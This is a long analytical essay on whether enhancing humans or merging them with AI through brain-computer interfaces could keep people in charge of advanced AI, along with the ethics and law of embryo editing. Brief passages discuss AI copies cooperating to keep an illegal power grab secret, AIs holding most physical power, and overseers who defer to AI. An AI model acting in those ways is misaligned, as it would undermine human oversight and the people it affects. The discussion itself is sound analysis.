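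Elon Musk's reasons are more defensive. In a 2018 interview (Axios, *Elon Musk*), he pointed out that when humans became much cleverer than other primates, they pushed the others into small habitats. He feared that AI might do the same to people, and gave "symbiosis" with AI as Neuralink's long-term aim. He repeated this aim in court in April 2026, describing the company's goal as "AI safety" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Neuralink's website gives a narrower purpose, to restore independence to people with unmet medical needs.

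Musk has also suggested that the slower partner could stay in charge if an AI layer served the whole brain the way reasoning serves the limbic system, a group of older brain structures involved in emotion. The limbic system does little of a person's reasoning, but it helps produce the desires that much of that reasoning serves. The comparison shows that a small part can direct a larger one. But the limbic system and the cortex grow in one body and die together, whereas a company could keep running its AI without the person.

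Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He wanted people and AI to form a single team instead, and called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He said the merge could involve electrodes, or people might simply become very close friends with a chatbot. He expected superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces all to happen.

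In January 2026, OpenAI made a more modest claim for Merge Labs, the company Altman co-founded. It described the mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to increase people's ability, agency and experience, and did not claim that this would keep a superintelligence under control. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports a first funding round of $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game billionaire Gabe Newell and others. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory that a device to help people imagine and understand more was "equally important as AGI itself" and would probably take many years.

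Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives the fullest argument. In an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that if researchers solved alignment and no dictator seized the result, people would be safe but would have no more say in the future than pets do. If a superintelligence is going to run the world, he would rather it were a human one. He would begin with software, and he prefers tools that involve a person at every step to agents that carry out a whole plan alone. An example of the tools he prefers is a drawing program in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. Brain-computer interfaces would come later and make the exchange between person and AI faster. He admits he could be "totally wrong" about this route and thinks people should explore about ten.

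The proposal also has the practical attraction of giving AI companies something to build and sell, which a ban would not do. But it would keep people in charge only if a person joined to an AI could compete with an AI working alone, the human part made the decisions that matter, and the connection gave neither the machine nor its owner a way to steer the person.

Brain-computer interfaces would also have to be ready in time. Wiblin thinks dangerous AGI could arrive within five or ten years, before interfaces have caught up. Kurzweil's dates raise the same problem. In his publisher's summary, AI becomes superintelligent during the 2030s and people connect their brains to it by 2045, so unmerged people might have to live alongside a superintelligence for between five and 15 years. They might not survive a hostile one long enough to merge with it. If it were friendly, people would already have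 solved the safety problem that Musk wants merging to solve, though Buterin's worry about living as pets would remain.

### The speed of a joined system

Keeping a person in the work limits its speed for the same reason that AI-written code speeds up a whole project only modestly. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. If a person supplies a share *p* of the original working time and a machine does the rest *k* times as fast as before, the whole task goes faster by a factor of:

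1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*)

The result can never exceed 1/*p*, however large *k* becomes. Suppose a task takes 100 hours, and a person must do ten of them. Even if the machine finishes its 90 hours instantly, the task still takes ten hours, so the pair can go at most ten times as fast. An implant that doubled the person's speed would raise the limit to 20. An AI that could also do the person's share would not have this limit.

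| Machine's speed-up | Person and AI | Person with implant and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 7.1 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 16.9 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 19.6 times | 1,000 times |

The implant helps in every row, but it does less to close the gap as the machine improves. The assumption that it doubles the person's speed is generous, since no implant has yet made a healthy person think faster.

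Some work has other delays that even an AI alone cannot avoid. If 50 of the 100 hours are spent waiting for a chemical reaction, an AI alone needs at least 50 hours, and a pair that includes ten hours of human work needs at least 60. Keeping the person then adds only a fifth to the time, which a careful laboratory might accept. The disadvantage of keeping a person is greatest in work done entirely on computers, such as software, financial trading and cyberattacks.

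Wiblin makes a similar objection with an analogy. Nobody who wanted to fly from New York to London as quickly as possible would build an aeroplane around a live bird, because the bird could contribute nothing and would slow the machine down. Buterin replies that intelligence, unlike flight, isn't easy to specify. Success often depends on politics, including deceiving others and detecting deception, which people evolved to be good at. He adds that current AI is already an aeroplane built around a bird, since companies train it on text and video that people made.

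AI has learned a great deal from people, as Buterin says, but a company can train a system on what people have written without keeping a person as part of it. To answer Wiblin, Buterin has to show that living people will keep contributing something the trained system lacks. He concedes that even if they contribute something now, competition might eventually remove them.

Kurzweil could object that the calculation treats the person's speed as fixed, whereas virtual neurons would make the person faster too. But the same problem would then arise within the person. The original brain would still limit the speed if every important thought had to pass through it. If thoughts could bypass it, the system could be extremely fast, but the part everyone agrees is human might have little influence on its decisions.

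A better reply is that being in charge need not take much time. A minister can approve in six minutes a plan that took officials 100 hours to write. If a person working with an AI did that small a share of the work, the pair could go up to 1,000 times as fast as people alone. But the minister depends on the officials for an honest summary, and a person who approves an AI's work in the same way needs the AI to report honestly. Merging on these terms would still require much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

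### Who decides in a human-AI team

Most research on human-AI teams uses screens rather than implants, but it shows whether people and machines can make good decisions together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone.

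In one of these experiments, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports accuracy of 55 per cent for people alone, 73 per cent for the AI alone and 69 per cent for the team. Each review was either real or fake, so whenever the person and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. If their errors were independent, a team that always chose the right answer when they disagreed would have scored about 88 per cent.

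*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the same review that teams of a person and an AI beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was the stronger partner, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. This counts against merging, because its supporters propose it for a future in which AI is far stronger than people at almost everything.

The 2024 review mostly covered older systems that classify or predict things, not the generative AI behind today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same group, found much the same pattern with far more evidence. Across 1,955 results, teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.35. This comparison slightly understates how well teams do, because the better partner is chosen after seeing the scores and luck sometimes decides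 which one looks better. That is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The results vary widely, and some teams beat both partners.

People sometimes overrule an AI that is right and sometimes follow one that is wrong. In a 2023 experiment described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Their accuracy was normally around 80 per cent, but it fell to between 20 and 45 per cent when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced this effect but did not remove it. A study of recruiters found that those given a better AI read job applications less carefully and did worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one. The radiologists and recruiters formally made every decision, but in practice they often relied on the AI instead of their own judgment.

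Better design can help keep people in charge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people and an AI checking whether statements from other AI systems were true. Combining their ratings based on the AI's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. People also checked facts more accurately with an AI assistant, but they trusted it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. An implant designed to keep people in control should therefore probably deliver evidence rather than conclusions, although this would give up some of the speed that makes an implant attractive.

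But when an AI's confidence determines whose rating counts, the AI strongly influences when people decide. As it improves, it will justifiably be confident more often, so people's ratings will count less often. This division of labour could be sensible at every stage and still leave people with very few decisions.

Chess players have already tried working with computers. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and the following year he played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both men used computers. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 without them. In a 2005 tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the strength of the player or the machine.

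Chess programs have since become much stronger. In top correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days before each move, almost all games now end in draws. This makes it hard to tell whether the people add anything, but it also suggests that careful people with plenty of time do little harm. In a fast game, a person could do little except accept the program's move. The period in which a good team could clearly beat a good program may have lasted only about a decade.

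The rules of chess fix the goal, so chess doesn't test whether people can choose one. Someone could reasonably leave every move to a machine and still decide which game to play. But in politics or research, people often discover what they want by working through the details, so someone who delegates them may end up approving goals the machine has shaped.

### Steering the person through the connection

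On Altman's account, people can lose some control to machines through a connection no closer than a screen. He wrote in 2017 that the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. He meant this partly as a warning, and said he had become extremely addicted to the internet.

A brain-computer interface could influence its user without sending anything into the brain. OpenAI expects AI to "interpret intent" from limited and noisy brain signals, much as the language model in Casey Harrell's speech implant already does. If a language model assigns "accept" nine times the probability of "reject" in some sentence, but the brain signal fits "reject" three times as well, the combined odds are three to one for "accept". The decoder then produces "accept" even if the person meant "reject". A clearer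 signal would correct the error, but until then, whoever trains the model helps determine what people appear to say.

Software can also change what people believe. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards showed that their own opinions had shifted towards it. These participants could see every suggestion on a screen and reject it, but a suggestion that came through an implant and felt like the person's own idea would be harder to notice.

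Devices that send signals into the brain offer more direct evidence. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose implant relieved his symptoms but made him manic. With the stimulation off, he could reason normally but was confined to bed. With it on, he could move but became so reckless that he had to live in a psychiatric hospital. The doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on. They could treat this as his own decision only because they could switch the device off and ask him. If a person had relied on an AI for years, switching it off might not restore an earlier self who could be asked.

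An implant can increase or reduce a person's sense of control. In an Australian trial, people with epilepsy received a device that warned them when a seizure was likely and left them to decide what to do. One participant, Rita Leggett, told researchers that the device had become part of her and that she felt more confident with it. Another said that the warnings took away a sense of control. The device had given Leggett more control over her life, but when the company that made it ran out of money, surgeons removed it despite her efforts to keep it.

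A joined mind would have the same problem on a larger scale if a company ran part of it on its own computers. The company could change the software, raise the price or close the service. Altman co-founded both OpenAI and Merge Labs, and the two companies will collaborate on AI models, so the builders of the AI and of the interface may have closely linked interests. Merge plans first to read from the brain, but its co-founder Mikhail Shapiro told Core Memory that ultrasound can potentially change brain activity too.

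Users could protect themselves to some extent. Open software would let outsiders look for hidden influence, and an interface that worked with several competing AI systems would keep any single company from controlling the whole connection. A physical switch would let people compare their judgements with and without the connection. Buterin wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead this work for reasons like these. These measures would make deliberate manipulation harder, but they would do less to limit the influence of a system that persuades people by being right most of the time.

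### Whether the person survives

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone who merged completely would still exist. Kurzweil and many other supporters think that a person is a pattern of information and survives as long as the pattern does, whatever material carries it. Schneider points out that a computer could run a copy of someone's pattern while the original was still alive. The copy and the original could then lead different lives, and since one person cannot be two people, having the right pattern is not enough to make the copy the same person.

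A supporter could reply that the pattern must also continue without a break, and that adding artificial parts slowly would preserve it. This requirement rules out surviving as a copy but may allow implants. But enhancement is meant to change the pattern. Adding a little memory seems harmless, while replacing most of someone's reasoning could end one mind and start another, and nobody has found a principled way to decide how much change is too much. Schneider also doubts that artificial parts would necessarily support consciousness. If they did not, a person might gradually lose all experience while continuing to talk as before.

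These doubts matter most to people considering merging, who may be risking their lives without knowing it, and are less decisive for everyone else. Children are different people from their parents, yet most people would not say that humanity loses control of its future when one generation succeeds another. A merged being might also be a new person and still care about the people around it. But supporters of merging could not then promise that people alive today would share in AI's growth, which is much of the appeal.

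People also would not all have the same chance to merge. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on, and predicts that the rich would merge and leave everyone else behind. Shapiro says Merge wants as many people as possible to be able to use its technology. Torres offers little evidence that companies would refuse to sell it widely, and most companies want more customers. Even so, if a few people merged some years before the rest, those few would be the only people in charge.

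### Accepting slower systems

People do not always choose the fastest system. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about 20 years, but tournaments still ban them and millions of people still watch humans play. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. People may keep a role even where AI is faster, if a mistake would be terrible or if human involvement is part of what people value.

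Slower systems can even be more profitable. Suppose an AI alone finishes 100 jobs in the time a supervised AI finishes ten, and each job earns $1,000. The AI alone makes a serious mistake in one job in 100, and supervision reduces this to one in 1,000. The supervised AI earns more if each mistake costs over about $91,000. But this assumes that supervision catches most mistakes, which the radiologists' experience makes doubtful. It also assumes that the owner pays for the mistakes. If other people do, the owner still gains by removing the supervisor.

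Law could change that by making owners liable or by requiring a person to take part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements that such a law might require. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and intervenes when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving every decision gives people the most control but slows decisions the most. Reviewing overall performance slows them very little, but the reviewer may discover harm to individuals only after it has happened.

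The European Union's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on these systems too much. But awareness may not prevent overreliance, and a law can more easily ensure that a person is present than that the person thinks independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which people made decisions with the help of a computer-generated score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it increased the racial disparity in their decisions, because they stayed too close to the number.

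Competition between countries is a harder problem. If one country required a person in every important decision and another did not, the second could gain an advantage wherever speed mattered. Wiblin told Buterin that the question comes down to whether governments can ban AI that works without people, which he thought would be "a heavy lift". Buterin's preferred tools might make such a ban more acceptable by giving companies and users a useful alternative. But people would stay in charge mainly because of the ban, and governments that could enforce it would not need to wait for brain implants, because people can supervise an AI through a screen.

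## Whose values the resulting minds would have

If machines or enhanced people become much more capable than everyone else, they will probably make the most important decisions. Whether that would be a disaster depends largely on their values. Some writers think we should ask the same question about both, which is whether they would be good successors. Others think enhanced people start with such an advantage that the two cases need separate answers.

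### Descendants of either kind

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks people exaggerate the difference between AI and our human descendants. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that our descendants would have had unfamiliar values even without AI. Human cultures are very adaptable, and over the past 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. Hanson expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. People could then live to see younger and more powerful generations whose values they find alien. He considers a hostile AI an extreme case of this, and doubts that it matters much whether the newcomers are made of metal or flesh.

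Hanson goes further in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of a person and their descendants. He says most of these have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. AI developers give their systems human tendencies such as friendship and respect for law, and those systems will tend to pass them on when they help build new ones. By his definition, AIs would therefore literally be our descendants. He compares fearing them to keeping everyone on Earth in case people born in space one day dominate.

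But people born in space would be people, so the comparison assumes part of its conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds a similar gap in the claim that AIs would inherit human values, since training an AI to fit into a human economy may teach it to behave acceptably there without giving it anything like those values.

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, asks what would make a more capable being's life good. He calls a being posthuman if its health, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any person can now reach without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people alive now. To illustrate, he imagines someone who at 170 feels stronger than ever, invents new forms of art and works to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

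An AI might have a life as good as a posthuman's, but that life would not benefit the people the AI replaced. This seems to favour enhancement, but the strongest enhancement methods work only before birth. A 40-year-old would stay as they are while other people's children became posthuman, so both routes lead to a world run by somebody else. Bostrom also sets aside conflict between humans and posthumans, so his argument doesn't show that the 40-year-old would be safe.

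### What enhanced people would inherit

MIRI would reply to Hanson that human descendants start with values much closer to ours. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, calls people "pre-aligned" because even the cleverest share the basic social motives of everyone else. Enhanced people would have ordinary emotions and roughly the same brain structure, and they would grow up in families. The claim covers only modest enhancement, a step or two beyond Einstein. MIRI wants these people to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, not to become one.

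Enhanced people also undoubtedly matter morally. Bostrom assumes that human and posthuman persons would have equal moral status, so a cleverer person's life might go better without that person counting for more. Nobody knows whether an AI has experiences. People could therefore mistakenly leave the future to machines that feel nothing, or mistreat huge numbers of machines that do feel.

A mind's moral status also limits how people can correct mistakes they made in shaping it. AI developers can test a system thousands of times, retrain it, and delete it if it behaves badly. Parents can teach an enhanced child, but they may not erase the child's personality and start again. So although enhancement begins with better motives, it allows fewer corrections. If AI systems turn out to have moral status too, some of what developers now do to them may be wrong. Hanson already describes a fully aligned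 AI as "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled".

Carlsmith answers with a thought experiment in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, and someone diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who has different values. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, since she never existed. This is a good defence of choosing an AI's values before building it, but a weaker one of retraining, because at some point during training someone may already exist.

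### How far human values agree

*If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that people differ in how much they care about others, but argues that people have some chance of telling who is kind and who is "somewhat sociopathic". It recommends enhancing people slowly, in an institution with good incentives, starting with those who are visibly altruistic.

That advice suits a treatment for adults, whose behaviour others can observe, but not the most promising methods, which would change embryos. A project could wait for the children to grow up and hire only the kindest, but the others would be just as intelligent and could work for anyone.

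In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith raises the more fundamental doubt that two goals can agree in every ordinary decision and still lead to very different results when someone pursues them to the extreme. A person who wants to maximise happiness and one who wants only to minimise suffering would both fund hospitals. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might empty it of life. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share several stations before heading to different towns.

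Yudkowsky uses this kind of reasoning to argue that an AI with slightly wrong values would produce a worthless future. One of his examples is a future without boredom, in which someone repeats a single perfect experience forever. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be happy with that. If that difference were enough to make the future worthless, many people would be as dangerous to one another as an AI that only maximizes paperclips. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and thinks many people would create a far better future than that AI would. He also distrusts judging people's values by what they would do after becoming superintelligent and taking control of the galaxies.

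A person with an IQ of 160 would still need colleagues, money and permission, and would mostly face choices on which different moral systems agree. "Pre-aligned" is a reasonable description of people with that much power, but relying on it for anyone with vastly more power would be rash.

Hanson points out that values can also drift over time. Carlsmith replies that it matters why they change. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone had explained to him why it was wrong, he might have been glad that later generations abolished it. Hanson thinks such changes have come mostly from competition and accident, and little from reasoning. If he's right, people might be horrified by their descendants' values even after fully understanding them. But this would be a reason to worry more about human descendants rather than less about AI.

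People's greatest fear about AI is that it will kill them. Hanson argued in 2023 that AIs were neither able nor inclined to kill everyone, and that there was no good reason to expect this to change soon. He also doubts that human descendants are much safer. Throughout history, younger generations have gained power over older ones without exterminating them, but he asks how sure anyone can be that this would continue if change became much faster. Nobody can be certain, but affection between parents and children gives some reason to expect that human descendants would spare their elders, and machines have no comparable bond with us.

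Great intelligence might itself weaken inherited values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection produced some human values in a way that gives people no reason to trust them. For example, people may favour their relatives only because genes for doing so spread. Dale and Saad warn that such arguments might lead an AI to become unaligned. An enhanced philosopher might also find the arguments convincing, but would probably still love their children, because arguments do not easily remove feelings.

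*HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that society would be worse at instilling values in extremely intelligent children, because adults would have trouble understanding them or noticing when they lied, and the children might have few peers. Raising IQ without raising wisdom could also make people more dangerous. In Benson-Tilsen's analogy, a three-year-old who suddenly acquired an adult's strength would do little damage with an adult's self-control, but the result would be disastrous without it.

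### Intelligence without better morals

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think this imbalance already threatens everyone. They start from the claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them to the same extent. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and eradicating it took a ten-year worldwide campaign. Persson and Savulescu think terrorists who released a modified virus at every major airport could kill as many people much faster.

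Better technology gives more people the means to do such things, and cognitive enhancement would speed up its development. So Persson and Savulescu want ordinary moral education to continue, but they also want scientists to look for drugs or genetic changes that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

Suppose that *n* people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each independently has a probability *p* of doing so. The chance that at least one does is:

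1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a million people have access to a weapon and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it, the chance that at least one of them will is 63 per cent. Tripling the number of people with access raises that to 95 per cent. Moral enhancement that halved each person's chance of using the weapon would lower the 63 per cent only to 39 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, it would have to cut each person's chance by a factor of about 100. Cutting the number of people with access by the same factor would work equally well. The argument therefore supports strict control of dangerous materials at least as much as it supports moral enhancement.

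Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, disputes the starting point. He cites Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who stopped a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009 and probably saved them all. Persson and Savulescu answer that Schuringa could save them only because somebody else had created the threat, and that stopping one attacker doesn't stop the next. They are right, but Harris is more persuasive when he says that much of moral improvement is cognitive. Racism, for example, depends partly on false beliefs, and education has helped to reduce it. He also doubts that any treatment could weaken bad aversions without weakening good ones, such as the aversion to torturers.

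Persson and Savulescu reply that knowledge is not enough, because people often know what is right and still fail to do it. Harris thinks virtue requires the freedom to do wrong. But some people are already so kind that they would never hurt anyone, and nobody considers them less free.

Harris and others understood Persson and Savulescu to want cognitive enhancement delayed until moral enhancement was ready. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, object that this would delay moral enhancement too. But in their 2011 paper, Persson and Savulescu reject such a delay for the same reason and say they want both kinds of enhancement. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, question whether the two are separate aims, because they think helping someone to think well partly involves promoting moral goods.

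Moral enhancement also shares a problem with AI alignment. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014), if people are too flawed to handle their own technology, the people who write the policy for improving everyone will be flawed too. In *Better living through chemistry*, Robert Sparrow argues that any such technology would give some people power over others and is much more likely to do harm than good.

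For now, this debate is far ahead of the science. Persson and Savulescu admit that effective treatments may come too late. Geneticists also have no test of kindness as reliable as an IQ test, and anyone hoping to be given power would have a reason to cheat on a kindness test. So if strong enhancement arrives in the next few decades, it will probably raise intelligence, while parents and teachers continue to shape character.

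### Choosing for a child

Those parents would also have made a choice their child could not agree to. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes two broad positions on such choices. Transhumanists think parents should normally be free to enhance their children, while bioconservatives, such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, generally oppose using technology to modify human nature.

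The best answer to the objection about consent is that no child agrees to their genes. A child chosen by embryo selection would probably not have existed otherwise, so it is hard to say that the choice wronged them. But an edited embryo could have developed without the edits, so a child harmed by them would have a real complaint. Parents do accept small risks for their children, such as those of vaccination, when the child would almost certainly approve later. Intelligence probably meets that condition more easily than a talent for the violin, because it is useful in so many different lives.

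Enhancing a child is harder to justify if the adults want the child to solve a particular problem. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, warns that parents may come to treat a selected child as an object, and that the child may disappoint them because of upbringing, genes or free choice. The people running an enhancement programme meant to make AI safe would need to accept that many of the children would go into other work, such as music or law.

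Inequality is a problem for both routes, but genetic advantages can also pass to the next generation. In *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025), Visscher, Gyngell, Yengo and Savulescu calculate that editing could greatly reduce a person's risk of several diseases, and warn that this might deepen health inequalities. If someone with a genetic gain of 50 IQ points has children with an unenhanced partner, and the effects add up, the children will inherit 25 of those points on average and the grandchildren 12.5. The gap would close fairly quickly if enhanced and unenhanced people had children together, but could last indefinitely if enhanced people mainly had children with one another.

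One remedy is to make enhancement free, or at least cheap. Benson-Tilsen thinks society would have a strong claim to equal access once the expensive early development was over. Even free access would not be enough at first. Today's polygenic scores work best for people of European descent, so families of other ancestries would gain less from the same treatment.

Competition could coerce parents into enhancing their children even if they had a legal right to refuse. If most children in a school were enhanced, parents who disliked the idea might feel they had no choice. But a ban would also override parents' wishes, and some benefits of intelligence don't come at anyone else's expense. For example, a cleverer doctor helps her patients even if every other doctor is just as clever. Compulsion by governments is still a serious possibility. Harris quotes an earlier paper in which Persson and Savulescu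 said that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, and Benson-Tilsen fears that a regime willing to force enhancement on people might also force them to work on AGI.

*Consent and its discontents* traces the idea of selecting for intelligence back to Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", made the first attempt at a standardised intelligence test and believed that races differed in inherited ability. In the twentieth century, eugenic programmes in American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom the states had labelled "feeble-minded", and those in Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000.

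Defenders of embryo selection reply that the great wrongs of eugenics were force and bad science, and that a couple choosing freely among their own embryos commits neither. This is a strong reply to the charge that the practices are the same, but it is less reassuring about contempt for people who score badly, which encouraged the use of force. Ishii expects selection to increase this kind of stigma. Bostrom distinguishes how well a life goes from how much a person counts. This is the right principle, but voters and officials have often ignored it.

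Ishii suggests that governments consider prohibiting polygenic selection, and perhaps later allow it for serious diseases that begin late in life. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care and that professional societies have warned it is not ready. These objections would justify caution about enhanced children even if nobody were building AI.

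### Who could take power

*If Anyone Builds It* admits that a group of enhanced geniuses might try to seize power. Benson-Tilsen describes a less deliberate version, in which the first large group of enhanced people form a close community and stop noticing one another's mistakes. Everyone else might trust them too much because they are so clever.

Even so, anyone who wanted to rule through enhanced people would have to win their cooperation. Suppose a secret, illegal plan needs 100 of them, and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 stay silent is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. If the plan instead uses 100 copies of one AI that all decide alike, the chance of silence is 90 per cent. For a close community of enhanced people, the chance would be somewhere between the two.

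Copying would also let a company with enough chips gain power much faster, because it would not have to wait for children to grow up. The company's owners, or the AI itself, might then no longer depend on workers and soldiers who can refuse orders.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay thinks people overestimate this danger because they imagine that all AIs would take the same side. Intelligent people could in principle unite against everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests. This argument may well hold for AIs from rival companies, but it is less convincing for copies of one system. Rival AIs could also still fight over a world in which people had little influence. Carlsmith also doubts that the laws now protecting people would hold if AIs had most of the physical power.

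One reason enhanced people could keep power longer than machines is that nobody would be allowed to switch them off. They could also hold office legally and pass their advantages to their children. But society would have decades of warning, and enhanced people would still grow old and die.

### Emulated people

A whole brain emulation has human motives but can be copied like software. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an economy in which emulations do almost all the work, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand people. A ruler could fill a government with copies of one loyal official. If the copies all made the same decision, the chance of keeping the illegal plan secret would again be 90 per cent, even though every conspirator had ordinary human feelings.

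An emulation's claim to moral status would be stronger than that of most AIs, since it would have a real person's memories and might insist that it was that person. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue would still deny that it felt anything. If an emulation does have moral status, deleting a copy at the end of a day's work might be killing someone. Equal rights would also be hard to apply. If every copy could vote, a rich candidate could win an election by copying supporters, but if all the copies of a person shared one vote, each would have less say than other people do.

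Emulations might not keep their human values for long, either. One running at 1,000 times normal speed would live through 1,000 years while its family and friends aged by one. Its owners could also alter it in ways no brain would survive. MIRI's confidence in enhanced researchers depends partly on their never having to stay sane while their minds grow millions of times larger, which an emulation might have to do.

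Choosing a kind and honest person to emulate would determine only what the emulation wanted at first. Even a government with no doubts about the person's character would need to limit how many copies anyone could run, how fast the copies ran and who could change them.

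## Whether one can be slowed without the other

At least 70 countries ban starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, but none bans building AGI. Governments have therefore slowed human enhancement without slowing AI, though people who want enhancement to come first would prefer the reverse. Their plan requires governments to restrain AI at least as firmly as they now restrain embryo editing, while letting enhancement advance.

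### Rules on embryos

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant laws, guidelines or treaties in 96 of them. The table divides those 96 by their policy on two activities, using additional counts from Dalhousie University (2020), where Baylis worked.

| Policy | Editing embryos for laboratory research | Using edited embryos to start a pregnancy |
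|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 23 (4 with exceptions) | 75 (5 with exceptions) |
| Explicitly permitted | 11 | 0 |
| No policy, or an unclear one | 62 | 21 |

South Africa briefly seemed to have become the first country to permit such pregnancies. In 2024 it issued research guidelines that appeared to allow them, although lawyers generally read its National Health Act of 2004 as a ban. Biopolitical Times' *South Africa Does Not Allow Heritable Human Genome Editing* quotes the head of the national ethics council as saying that the ban still applied. *Section on heritable human genome editing withdrawn* (Mahomed, Ramsay and Pepper, 2025) reports that the council later removed the disputed passage.

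China became stricter after He Jiankui edited the embryos of twin girls. A court jailed him for three years for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 a new law made implanting an edited embryo a crime in itself. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he is now free and has resumed gene-editing research without government support.

Since December 2015, the United States Congress has blocked trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, using the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead of a criminal ban. A clause in the agency's annual funding stops it from considering these trials. The FDA must treat an application as if it had never arrived, and nobody can legally run the trial without the agency's permission. The clause doesn't cover embryo selection, which changes no DNA, so an American couple can pay a company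 to find their embryo with the highest predicted IQ even though they can't join a trial that edits an embryo to prevent a fatal disease.

Private laboratory work can continue. Cathy Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, according to Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Tie's next company, Origin Genomics, is testing gene repair on cells in New York and hopes to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks.

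If a company like Tie's succeeded, it could look for a country without a ban. The 2020 survey found no ban in 31 of its 106 countries and left out about 90 others. This has already happened with three-person IVF, which replaces a small part of an egg's DNA to prevent certain diseases. The American budget clause blocks it, but a 2026 investigation by the medical news site STAT found that clinics in countries without rules now sell it routinely. A ban can delay a technique and make it scarcer without stopping it everywhere.

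### Drugs and implants

The FDA approves a drug or an implant for a stated use after weighing its benefits against its risks, and the risks of brain surgery are much harder to justify for a healthy person. American law doesn't limit approval to treatments for disease, but companies have little reason to seek approval for use in healthy people before use in patients.

Human enhancement would be much harder to slow without slowing medicine than without slowing AI. Once the FDA has approved a product, doctors can generally prescribe it for other purposes. Healthy people already use modafinil and methylphenidate, and a willing surgeon might one day put an approved speech implant into someone who can talk. A government that wanted to prevent this might have to restrict the medical treatment too. The same is true of genetics, since the methods for lowering a child's risk of heart disease would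 also work for raising intelligence, with a different list of genetic variants.

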